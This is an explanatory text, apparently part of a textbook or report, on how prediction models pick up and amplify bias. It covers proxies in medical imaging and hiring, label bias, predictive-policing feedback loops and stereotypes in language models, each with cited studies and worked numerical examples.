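In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how well patient characteristics can be detected in a model's embeddings and how much predictions of medical findings depend on them. Embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a model summarises an image or a text, and the study used those of 230,697 chest X-rays. A patient's sex could be detected with an AUC of 0.942, but removing that information lowered the AUC for predicting medical findings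 by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to detect (AUC 0.774), but removing information about it lowered the AUC for predicting findings by 0.018. The strength of the association between a characteristic and the recorded findings explained about half of the variation in these losses.

The method removed only what a simple linear formula could use, and a more flexible model could still recover sex almost perfectly. When Kim and colleagues removed information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the gaps in predictive performance (AUC) between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow.

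Removing inputs that reveal group membership has a clearer benefit when the recorded outcomes are biased. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the researchers mislabelled some of the disadvantaged group and deleted the most revealing inputs one by one. The mislabelling widened the gap between groups less as more of these inputs were deleted, especially in the income data, where the full set of inputs was a good predictor of sex.

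### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case of stand-in features is an abandoned Amazon hiring tool that rated applicants from one to five stars. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relied on five anonymous sources. Amazon's team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

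By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-rating tool did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon neutralised the specific terms it had found, but could not guarantee that the models would not sort applicants by others. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team behind the tool by early 2017.

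Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's report doesn't give the size of the penalty or any measure of accuracy, and it doesn't establish whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool.

It also does not specify the recorded outcome, so the cause is hard to identify. If the models learned to distinguish people Amazon had hired from people it had rejected, a male majority among applicants would not by itself produce a penalty for women, but prejudiced hiring decisions could. If the models instead rewarded any résumé that resembled earlier ones, the male majority might have been enough.

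### What medical images reveal

Demographic clues are harder for a developer to find in an image than in a résumé, which can be searched for revealing words. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a test on 480 chest X-rays in which a model's embeddings predicted patients' demographic characteristics more accurately than three experienced radiologists did.

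*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment on when this matters, first published in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023). The experiment used skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, with eleven pairings of a dataset and a characteristic such as age or sex. In each pairing, the researchers relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on the originals.

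They also measured how well the group could be predicted from the images, and the AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. The mislabelling caused statistically significant losses of accuracy only where the AUC was above 0.9, and these losses were mainly in the mislabelled group.

The explanation starts from what the model estimates. For two groups, A and B, its score for an image approximates a weighted average:

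score = (chance that the patient is in A) × (share of similar A patients recorded as ill) + (chance that the patient is in B) × (share of similar B patients recorded as ill)

Take a doubtful kind of scan, for which 60% of patients in both groups are really ill. If the records miss a quarter of the ill people in B, they list 60% of these A patients as ill but only 45% of these B patients. The scores then depend on whether the scan reveals the group:

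| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reveals the group | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Scan doesn't reveal it, groups of equal size | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Scan doesn't reveal it, B is 80% of patients | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, a model that can tell the groups apart diagnoses patients in A and misses those in B. A model that can't tell them apart gives both groups the same score. If the groups are equal in size, A's correct labels keep that score above the cut-off, and the model diagnoses both. If most patients are in B, the model misses both groups, and a comparison between them would show no gap. Illness is less likely to be missed on clear-cut scans, because a scan that always indicates illness would still score 0.75 in B.

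The models' embeddings are consistent with this explanation. After training on the mislabelled data, the embeddings contained more information about the group when the images did. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant link between the two.

Images can also contain clues to where they came from, which a model can use as shortcuts. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler, so that a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that checks a dataset for such shortcuts before training. In one image dataset, it rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks, all of which a developer checking only for race and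 sex would have missed.

### Describing applications with a rubric

Text embeddings can reveal a person's group as readily as images do. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then created biased records by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5.

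To measure a model's bias, they produced a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. The bias is the average difference between the model's scores for the two versions. For a model that predicts the biased records as well as its inputs allow, they proved that:

bias = bias₀ + 2b × (π_male − π_female)

Here bias₀ is the bias the model would have if it had learned from the correct scores, and 2b is the advantage the records give men. The last term is the difference between the two versions in the estimated probability, given the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. If changing the clues doesn't alter the inputs, this term is zero and the model has none of the added bias. The formula assumes that the error in the records depends only on the applicant's gender.

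With a standard text embedding, the last term was 0.91 and bias₀ was −0.64, so a b of 1 gives men an advantage of about 1.2 points. The embeddings revealed gender with an AUC of 99.6%. Removing names, pronouns and other explicit clues before creating the embeddings lowered the AUC only to 81.3%.

Isley and colleagues instead worked with admissions officers to draw up a rubric of 396 items that the officers considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects, years of work in each sector and the strength of a referee's endorsement. A language model then extracted these items from each application. A classifier could predict gender from the items with an AUC of only 61.7%, and admissions models based on them showed almost no bias at any value of b.

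The researchers simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants. When b was 2.5, the embedding model selected almost no women, and the average correct score of the admitted class fell. Across the whole range of b, the rubric models selected the classes with the highest correct scores and the most even balance of men and women.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because the team based the rubric on the guide that the officers had used to produce the "correct" scores. A second test replaced those scores with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses, and the rubric models again selected stronger students than the embedding models did.

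A rubric offers less protection when the bias concerns one of its criteria. In another simulation, the records were biased in favor of degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men than women had taken. The rubric models still treated male and female versions of an application alike, but they gave these degrees too much weight. When the bias was large enough, they selected a weaker class than the embedding models did.

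The negative value of bias₀ means that the embedding model marked men down even without any added bias. The officers' scores showed no significant gender gap among applicants with similar rubric items. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that were more common among women, so the model used gender to stand in for them. They point out that Amazon's tool could have penalised women for a similar reason, even if the company's past decisions had been fair.

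### One model or several

If an input means different things in different groups, a developer can include group membership as an input and let the weight on the original input vary by group, or fit a separate model for each group, with fewer examples for each model. In one X-ray dataset, mislabelling ill women also made predictions less accurate for men. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the model having in effect split the data by sex.

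In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue for including race as a model input. They predicted colorectal cancer over ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease is a risk factor, but earlier studies had found that doctors record it less reliably for Black patients. In these data, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants reported a family history, although Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer.

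A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants. A model without race compromised, raising everyone's odds by 26%. The researchers compared it with a model that included race and allowed family history to have a different weight for each group:

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
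| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUC, everyone | 0.606 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the riskier half | 66.1% | 74.4% |

Ranking improved only slightly, and the improvement for the whole sample could be due to chance. Calibration improved more clearly, because the model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. The second model also gave Black participants without a reported family history a higher risk than similar White participants, so these results reflect two changes combined.

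Missing family histories probably do not explain the whole difference between the groups. If twice as many Black participants had a family history as reported one, and it raised their risk as much as it did White participants', only about 6% of those listed without a history would actually have one. A reported history would then still raise the odds by about two-thirds. Inaccurate reports or real differences in risk must also play a part. The case for including race holds whatever the explanation, as long as reported family history predicts differently in the two groups.

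Designers can also include race in a formula without good reason. An older calculation of kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the unproven assumption that they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that this made their kidneys appear healthier than they were, and delayed diagnoses and access to transplants.

Removing a group or its stand-ins from a model's inputs tends to help when they mainly predict errors in the recorded outcome, as in the employer's files, but tends to hurt when the recorded outcome is sound and the group shows how to interpret the other inputs, as in the cancer study. Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not improve predictions if the outcome is biased or the model overfits. If both the outcome and the inputs are unreliable for one group, the developer needs at least a sample with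 the target outcome to tell which effect is larger. The developer may also have no legal choice, since US lenders generally may not base decisions on race, even if that would improve predictions.

### The cut-off

A cut-off can introduce bias even when a model ranks people well. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of two dense categories. In each experiment they did this only for one make of scanner, or for a random third of the images. They then set the cut-off to give a 10% false positive rate, using either the correct labels or equally biased ones.

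The table shows the share of dense images that the models detected in the mislabelled group:

| Mislabelled group | No mislabelling | Cut-off set on correct labels | Cut-off set on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of images | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm (3% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE (8%) | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic (89%) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

The large drop for Hologic occurs because, under the biased labels, a mislabelled image that the model correctly marks as dense counts as a false positive. By the dataset's totals, about a fifth of all the images labelled "not dense" would really have been dense, twice the share that the 10% limit allowed the model to mark. The cut-off therefore had to rise until the model missed many of them. The true false positive rate for Hologic images fell to 1.2%, instead of the intended 10%.

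Setting the cut-off with correct labels almost eliminated the damage for Hologic, even though the model had learned from biased ones. It helped much less with the smaller makes, because the model could tell the scanners apart and had learned to give lower scores to images from the mislabelled make, while the shared cut-off depended mostly on Hologic images.

### The number that picks the winner

Developers usually try several models and keep the one with the best test result. In the admissions study, this would have favoured the wrong inputs, because the embedding models had smaller errors than the rubric models when tested against the biased scores, but the rubric models did best against the correct scores. Adding the embeddings to the rubric reduced the error on the biased scores but increased it on the correct ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem about extra inputs predicts.

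A performance measure can hide bias even when the recorded outcome is sound. In the cancer study, the models with and without race differed in overall AUC by only 0.007, so a developer might reasonably have chosen the simpler one, without race. But if a clinic offered screening to the half of patients with the highest predicted risk, that choice would reduce the Black share of those offered it from 74% to 66%. Checking calibration for each group would have revealed the problem.

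## How models enlarge past patterns and shape their own future data

When a model repeats a pattern, its output has the same proportions as its training data. If one district has 60% of the recorded crimes, the model predicts that 60% of future crimes will happen there. Some models produce a stronger pattern than their data contain. Researchers call this amplification, and it can happen in a single round of training. Entrenching a pattern takes many rounds and a feedback loop, in which predictions influence the data used for later predictions. For instance, police who patrol where software predicts crime may find more crime there, which is then added to next month's data.

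### Why the best guess exaggerates

Suppose a model has to label the cook in a photograph as a woman or a man. Some photographs are unclear, perhaps because the cook is facing away, and 67% of the cooks in those are women. If nothing else in the image helps, the model could answer "woman" every time, or for a random 67% of the photographs:

| Answer for unclear photographs | Accuracy | Women in the output | Women mislabelled | Men mislabelled |
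|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "woman" | 67% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| "Woman" for a random 67% | 56% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

Always answering "woman" produces the fewest errors, all of which misclassify men as women. Guessing "woman" and "man" in proportion to the data would preserve the original pattern but lower accuracy by 11 percentage points. Maximizing accuracy therefore strengthens the pattern, and would do so even if every label in the training data were correct.

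The exaggeration comes from the cut-off. A calibrated model gives each unclear photograph a 67% chance of showing a woman, and those scores average 67%, but the cut-off labels every one of those photographs "woman". Someone who only wants to know how many cooks are women can avoid the exaggeration by averaging the scores.

Real collections mix clear and unclear photographs. If half the photographs are clear, women are 67% of the cooks in each half, and a model labels the clear half correctly but labels every cook in the unclear half "woman", women make up 83.5% of the cooks in its output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) reported a similar figure in *Men Also Like Shopping*, the study that drew attention to amplification. They trained a model on about 60,000 images to label activities and the people doing them. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions.

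Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, amplification averaged five percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Zhao and colleagues then required the model's predicted shares of men and women in each activity to stay close to those in the training data. This reduced average amplification by about 40% with almost no loss of performance, presumably because it mainly changed labels where the model had assigned almost equal probabilities to "man" and "woman".

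### When training amplifies a pattern

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) separates the bias amplification needed for accuracy from the part caused by a flaw in training. The first kind occurs when the inputs are less informative than the base rate. In one theoretical case, 75% of examples belong to one class and the inputs barely distinguish the two classes. The most accurate model possible then puts about 99% of examples in the larger class. The effect was smaller in a real diabetes dataset, where the larger class made up 66% of the records and about 74% of the predictions.

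The avoidable kind occurs when there are too few training examples. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps, tends to put too much weight on slightly informative inputs. If more of these inputs point towards one answer than the other, the model gives that answer too often, even if both answers are equally common in the data. Leino and colleagues removed such inputs from the last stage of a model that predicted whether a photograph of a face was labelled "attractive". This eliminated 95% of the excess, and the method did not reduce accuracy in any of their experiments.

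Amplification also depends on whether the group is easier to recognise than the answer. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups by inverting some images, and made inverted images more likely to have one of two answers. Inversion was easy to detect, so early in training the models relied on it heavily and amplified its link with the answer. Amplification fell as the models learned to recognise the objects in the images. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the answer was easier to recognise than the group, the models initially weakened the link instead.

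If this carries over to people, hiring models are at risk of amplifying bias, because a résumé often reveals an applicant's sex more clearly than their ability. The experiments also suggest that developers can partly control amplification. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced it, and medium-sized models amplified less than very small or very large ones. The settings that minimised amplification differed slightly from those that maximised accuracy.

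A model can also serve a minority group poorly because training stopped too soon. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove in *When majority rules, minority loses* that when one group is much smaller than another, training can spend a long time approaching a model that suits only the majority. In one experiment, where the minority made up about 3% of the images, a model fitted to the majority alone needed another 469 passes through the data to adapt to the minority as well, although its weights changed by only about 0.6% overall. A developer could easily stop before then, because the average error barely improves.

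More training does not always reduce bias amplification. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a different problem, in which one model trained on two groups has a larger gap in error between them than two separate models would. In its analysis, stopping training early can reduce this gap. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of amplification a test has measured before changing the training time.

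Even for the original meaning, the result depends on the measure used. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) criticises the cooking study's measure for mixing different types of amplification and ignoring differences in how common the groups are. Hall and colleagues used the paper's proposed replacement.

### What image generators are compared with

Image generators appear to amplify stereotypes strongly, but part of the effect can come from a poor comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined the generator Stable Diffusion, whose training images are public. For 62 occupations, they measured how far the share of women was from 50% in the training images and in the generated ones. The difference between those two distances is the amplification:

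| Comparison | Amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All training captions that mention the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.7 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

The way people write captions explains this. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics included the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompt "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions without gender, which mostly accompany pictures of men. For engineers, women appeared in 25% of all training images but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't include gender. Women also appeared in 10% of the generator's images of engineers, so it had repeated the pattern in that second group.

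The value in the last row of the table is low partly because many captions specified which gender to draw. When those captions were excluded, amplification was still only 2.1 points.

Other studies compare generated images with the workforce. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. On average, women's share of the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the version. The gap was largest in the third version and smallest in the fourth. One version showed women in 22% of its pictures of social workers, an occupation that is 82% female.

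*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that images from Gen-4 exaggerated the gender imbalance in US occupations by 44%, while those from Nova Canvas and Titan reduced it. Comparing images with the workforce shows whether they are realistic, but not whether the model amplified an imbalance in its training data, because the training images may already have contained too few women.

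### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Now suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records list 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. In each round, the police make ten patrols, and each patrol records one crime. The table shows the first district's share of all recorded crime under two ways of assigning patrols:

| Rounds completed | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the leading district |
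|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 5 | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 60% | 96% |

If the police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the first district gets six patrols a round and the second gets four. The ratio of records stays at 60:40, or averages 60:40 if each patrol is assigned at random in that proportion. Even a thousand new records don't correct the original error. If the police always patrol the district with the most recorded crime, that district's share of the records grows even though its crime doesn't increase.

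The second policy would look excellent in an ordinary test. All the newly recorded crimes took place in the first district, so a model that always predicts the first district matches the records every time, even though half of the actual crimes happen in the second district.

The loop exists because the model uses the number of crimes discovered to measure how common crime is. Dividing by the number of patrols would expose the error, since six patrols found six crimes and four found four, or one crime per patrol in each case. In the stop-and-frisk example, extra searches lowered a group's predicted risk because the model used the share of searches that found contraband rather than the number that did.

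The initial gap can arise without prejudice. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term effects of automated decisions, gives a brief rise in crime and an inaccurate prediction as possible starting points. Patrols may also prevent crime. If they prevented more than they uncovered, records in the first district would grow more slowly and the police would eventually shift their attention to the second. The balance probably varies by offence, since a visible patrol may deter a burglar but uncover drug possession.

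### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop with an urn model from probability theory. The balls in the urn represent recorded crimes, red for one district and black for the other. Each day, the police draw a ball, send an officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

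When officers are equally likely to discover a crime in both districts, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, not on crime. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the share usually ends up between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

If the crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. The second district should get about 52% of patrols, but its share approaches 100%.

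This can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the second district's share would typically take over a million patrols to reach two-thirds. The process is faster when the rates differ more, or when old records drop out, as they do in software that uses only recent crimes. The researchers ran a version with estimated rates of drug use from two Oakland districts, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first district should have received 57% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

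The cause is that a district's crime rate and its share of patrols both affect how many crimes enter the records. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to each district, and let s₁ and s₂ be the districts' shares of patrols. New records then arrive in the ratio

s₁λ₁ : s₂λ₂

when they should arrive in the ratio λ₁ : λ₂. The correction is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new record only if the two balls have different colours. A crime in the first district therefore enters the data with probability s₂, and one in the second with probability s₁. Both sides of the ratio now contain s₁s₂, which cancels out.

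In the example with 60 and 40 records, the police would keep 40% of the crimes they discovered in the first district and 60% of those in the second. This would leave 2.4 crimes a round from each district, so the first district's share would move towards 50%. Statisticians similarly give less weight to people whom a survey was more likely to include.

The correction only filters the data, so it can work without changing the prediction software. But the police must keep visiting both districts and record how often they patrol each one and which crimes patrols discovered. The proof also assumes that officers discover crimes at the rate they happen. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if officers are better at finding crime, or more inclined to record it, in some districts than in others.

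### The Oakland simulation

Before the urn analysis, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a simulation in *To predict and serve?* that applied an algorithm published by the American company PredPol to real police records. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes and aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same area. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a common explanation of why this approach works better for earthquakes: seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake gets recorded wherever it happens, whereas police do not observe crime so evenly.

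Lum and Isaac compared drug crimes in Oakland's police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and census data. The estimates suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city and about equally common among racial groups. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

The researchers then ran the algorithm for each day of 2011 to see where it would have sent police. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, repeating a pattern already in the police records. To study the feedback loop, they added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the algorithm's predictions for targeted areas rose further and further above those for other areas.

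The 20% was an assumption, and Oakland's police did not use the algorithm. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if patrols uncovered more crime, but it does not measure how much more they actually uncover.

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group answered several objections from critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. The group replied that the Oakland data also included reports that had not led to an arrest. Critics also said that people do not always take drugs where they live, which could make the estimates of drug use wrong. The group replied that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and that the loop would appear whether or not the estimates were right.

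The most important objection was that PredPol does not predict drug crime. The researchers had chosen drugs because surveys provide an independent estimate of drug use. But drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so records of it depend heavily on where officers look. The loop is probably weaker for burglary or robbery.

PredPol said that its software uses no data on race and that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" (The Markup, 2021). This does not answer the criticism, because location can stand in for race. The developers' randomised trial in Los Angeles is better evidence in the software's favour. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the trial found no significant racial differences in arrests between days when the algorithm chose where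 to patrol and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time, and it would not reveal a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared.

### Crimes that victims report

A victim can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so reports provide information that doesn't depend on earlier predictions. Ensign and colleagues added reports to the urn model and found that they weaken the loop but don't remove it. For the districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, the model gives the second district 53.6% of patrols in the long run. Its correct share is 52.4%, and without reports it would get 100%.

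That result assumes that people in both districts report the same share of crimes. If two districts have equal crime but victims report 50% of it in one and 30% in the other, the first will have 62.5% of the reports. Because of this label bias, a model trained only on those reports will overestimate the first district's share of crime indefinitely, even if there is no feedback loop.

Semsar and colleagues describe a study in which Akpinar and others simulated crime in Bogotá, using surveys of how many people in each district were victims and how many told the police. Both models the researchers used predicted too few hot spots in districts where people reported less crime.

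In the United States, victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022. An earlier government study found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report crimes than white and richer ones, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Predictions based on victims' reports could therefore still send too many patrols to poorer areas. Patrols might also affect reporting, for example if people find it easier to approach an officer who is already there.

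### Checking predictions in Plainfield

Few outsiders have compared the predictions of predictive policing software with later crimes. The Markup did so for Plainfield, New Jersey, in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Plainfield's police had a contract with PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. Each prediction was for one type of crime, during a particular shift, in a box about 500 feet across. The journalists excluded boxes that police had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. That left 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018.

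Fewer than 100 of these predictions matched the type, place and time of a reported crime, a rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

The low rate partly reflects the number of predictions, about 80 a day. Police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, so even if each crime had matched one prediction, the rate would have been only 1.4%. The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which is a more informative measure. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and pointed out that officers already know where crimes tend to happen.

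Only reported crimes could count as matches in the comparison, so it doesn't measure how well the software predicted unreported ones. It also provides little evidence about feedback loops, because Plainfield's police hardly used the predictions. They visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes, and officials said even those visits were coincidental. The results might be better in a city with more crime, since Geolitica had warned another department that its software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

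Geolitica did not respond to the findings and planned to close at the end of 2023. Another company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol-management product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code for predicting crime.

### Software compared with older methods

Police departments that stop using such software still have to decide where to patrol, often using the same records. In "hot spots policing", they use simpler statistics to find areas with many past crimes. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018.

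Predictive policing and hot spots policing both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. The direction of the bias was less predictable than the Oakland study might suggest. In simulations using all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's algorithm and one version of hot spots policing both tended to send a growing share of officers to White neighbourhoods.

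A limited number of patrols may be enough to create hot spots. Semsar and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which crime was spread at random, but police went only to the ten areas with the highest predicted crime. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days, and none appeared when the researchers removed the feedback. The earlier researchers blamed the algorithm, but Semsar and colleagues point out that the limit of ten areas could have had the same effect. If so, a better algorithm would not fix the problem unless police also patrolled some areas with low predicted crime or corrected the records for where they had patrolled.

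## Bias learned from human text and from other models

A language model, the kind of software that runs a chatbot, learns by predicting the next word in a vast collection of web pages, books and other texts written by people. It gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probability of the word the author used. Suppose the collection contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 900 of them and "he" in 100. The model's probability for "she" then moves towards 90%, just as the lender's scores moved towards past repayment rates. That figure reflects what people wrote about nurses. It may not match the share of nurses who are women, and it is a poor guide to any particular nurse.

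A stereotype in a model's output isn't always an inaccurate prediction. If a user asks for a story and the model makes the nurse a woman, the character is fictional, so the output isn't wrong about anyone. But if the user supplies a report about a male nurse and a female doctor, and the model's summary swaps their jobs, the summary is wrong about both people. The same association between gender and occupation could produce both outputs.

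Most chatbots go through a further stage of training, in which people rate the model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Raters will mark down an answer that insults an ethnic group. They are less likely to notice that the model would have judged the same person differently if that person had another name or wrote in another dialect, because they usually see only one version of the prompt.

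Reward models can also be biased. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that they often prefer standard English to African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), they were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect.

### When the stereotype gives the wrong answer

Pronouns provide a simple test of whether a model relies on gender stereotypes. In "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she needed the address", "she" refers to the mechanic. Changing "she" to "he" doesn't change who needed the address, but it makes the sentence fit the stereotype of a male mechanic. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes WinoBias, a widely used collection of such sentences that has equal numbers of male and female pronouns and includes both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions.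 A model that ignored stereotypes would score equally well on both versions.

Suppose a model decides whether a pronoun refers to a mechanic or a receptionist by multiplying the odds from two clues. The wording favours the mechanic, the correct answer, by 3 to 1. The learned association between gender and occupation favours the mechanic by 4 to 1 if the pronoun is "he" and the receptionist by 4 to 1 if it is "she". The combined odds on the mechanic are 12 to 1 with "he" but only 3 to 4 with "she", so the model wrongly chooses the receptionist when the pronoun is "she". If the wording were clearer and favoured the mechanic by 20 to 1, the model would answer correctly with either pronoun.

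When Jieyu Zhao, who had led the study of cooking photographs, and colleagues released WinoBias in 2018, three systems of the time scored on average about 21 points higher out of 100 on the stereotypical sentences. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports gender-bias scores on WinoBias for newer models, using clean sentences and sentences with added language mistakes. A higher score means more bias, and model sizes are in billions of weights:

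| Model | Clean sentences | Sentences with the most mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 3.2 (24) | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 6.7 | 12.2 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models had less bias. Mistakes in the test sentences increased bias in every model, which the odds calculation would predict if the mistakes made the wording a weaker clue. All five models are small compared with the leading models of 2026, which may be less biased. But WinoBias has been public for years, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* warns that newer models may have seen its sentences in training, so a low bias score could partly come from memorization.

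Newer models can be worse than older ones at judging how sure to be about a pronoun. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), Gemma-2-9B had the worst calibration on WinoBias of the models tested and leaned strongly towards male pronouns, while the much older GPT-J-6B was among the best calibrated.

### The same message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' predictions about a person change with the dialect the person writes in. The test used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. For example, "they be feelin too real", from a tweet about bad dreams, became "they feel too real". The researchers also used tweets that were not translations of each other, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.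 They put each tweet or translation into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of different next words.

The study covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the most common stereotypes of Black Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When matching writers to jobs, the models linked standard English most strongly to occupations such as professor, psychologist and economist, and African American English to cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian.

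Hofmann and colleagues then gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures don't estimate the effect on real verdicts. But they show that a model's decision about someone can depend on grammar that is irrelevant to the question.

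The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes, so a general bias against non-standard text does not adequately explain the results.

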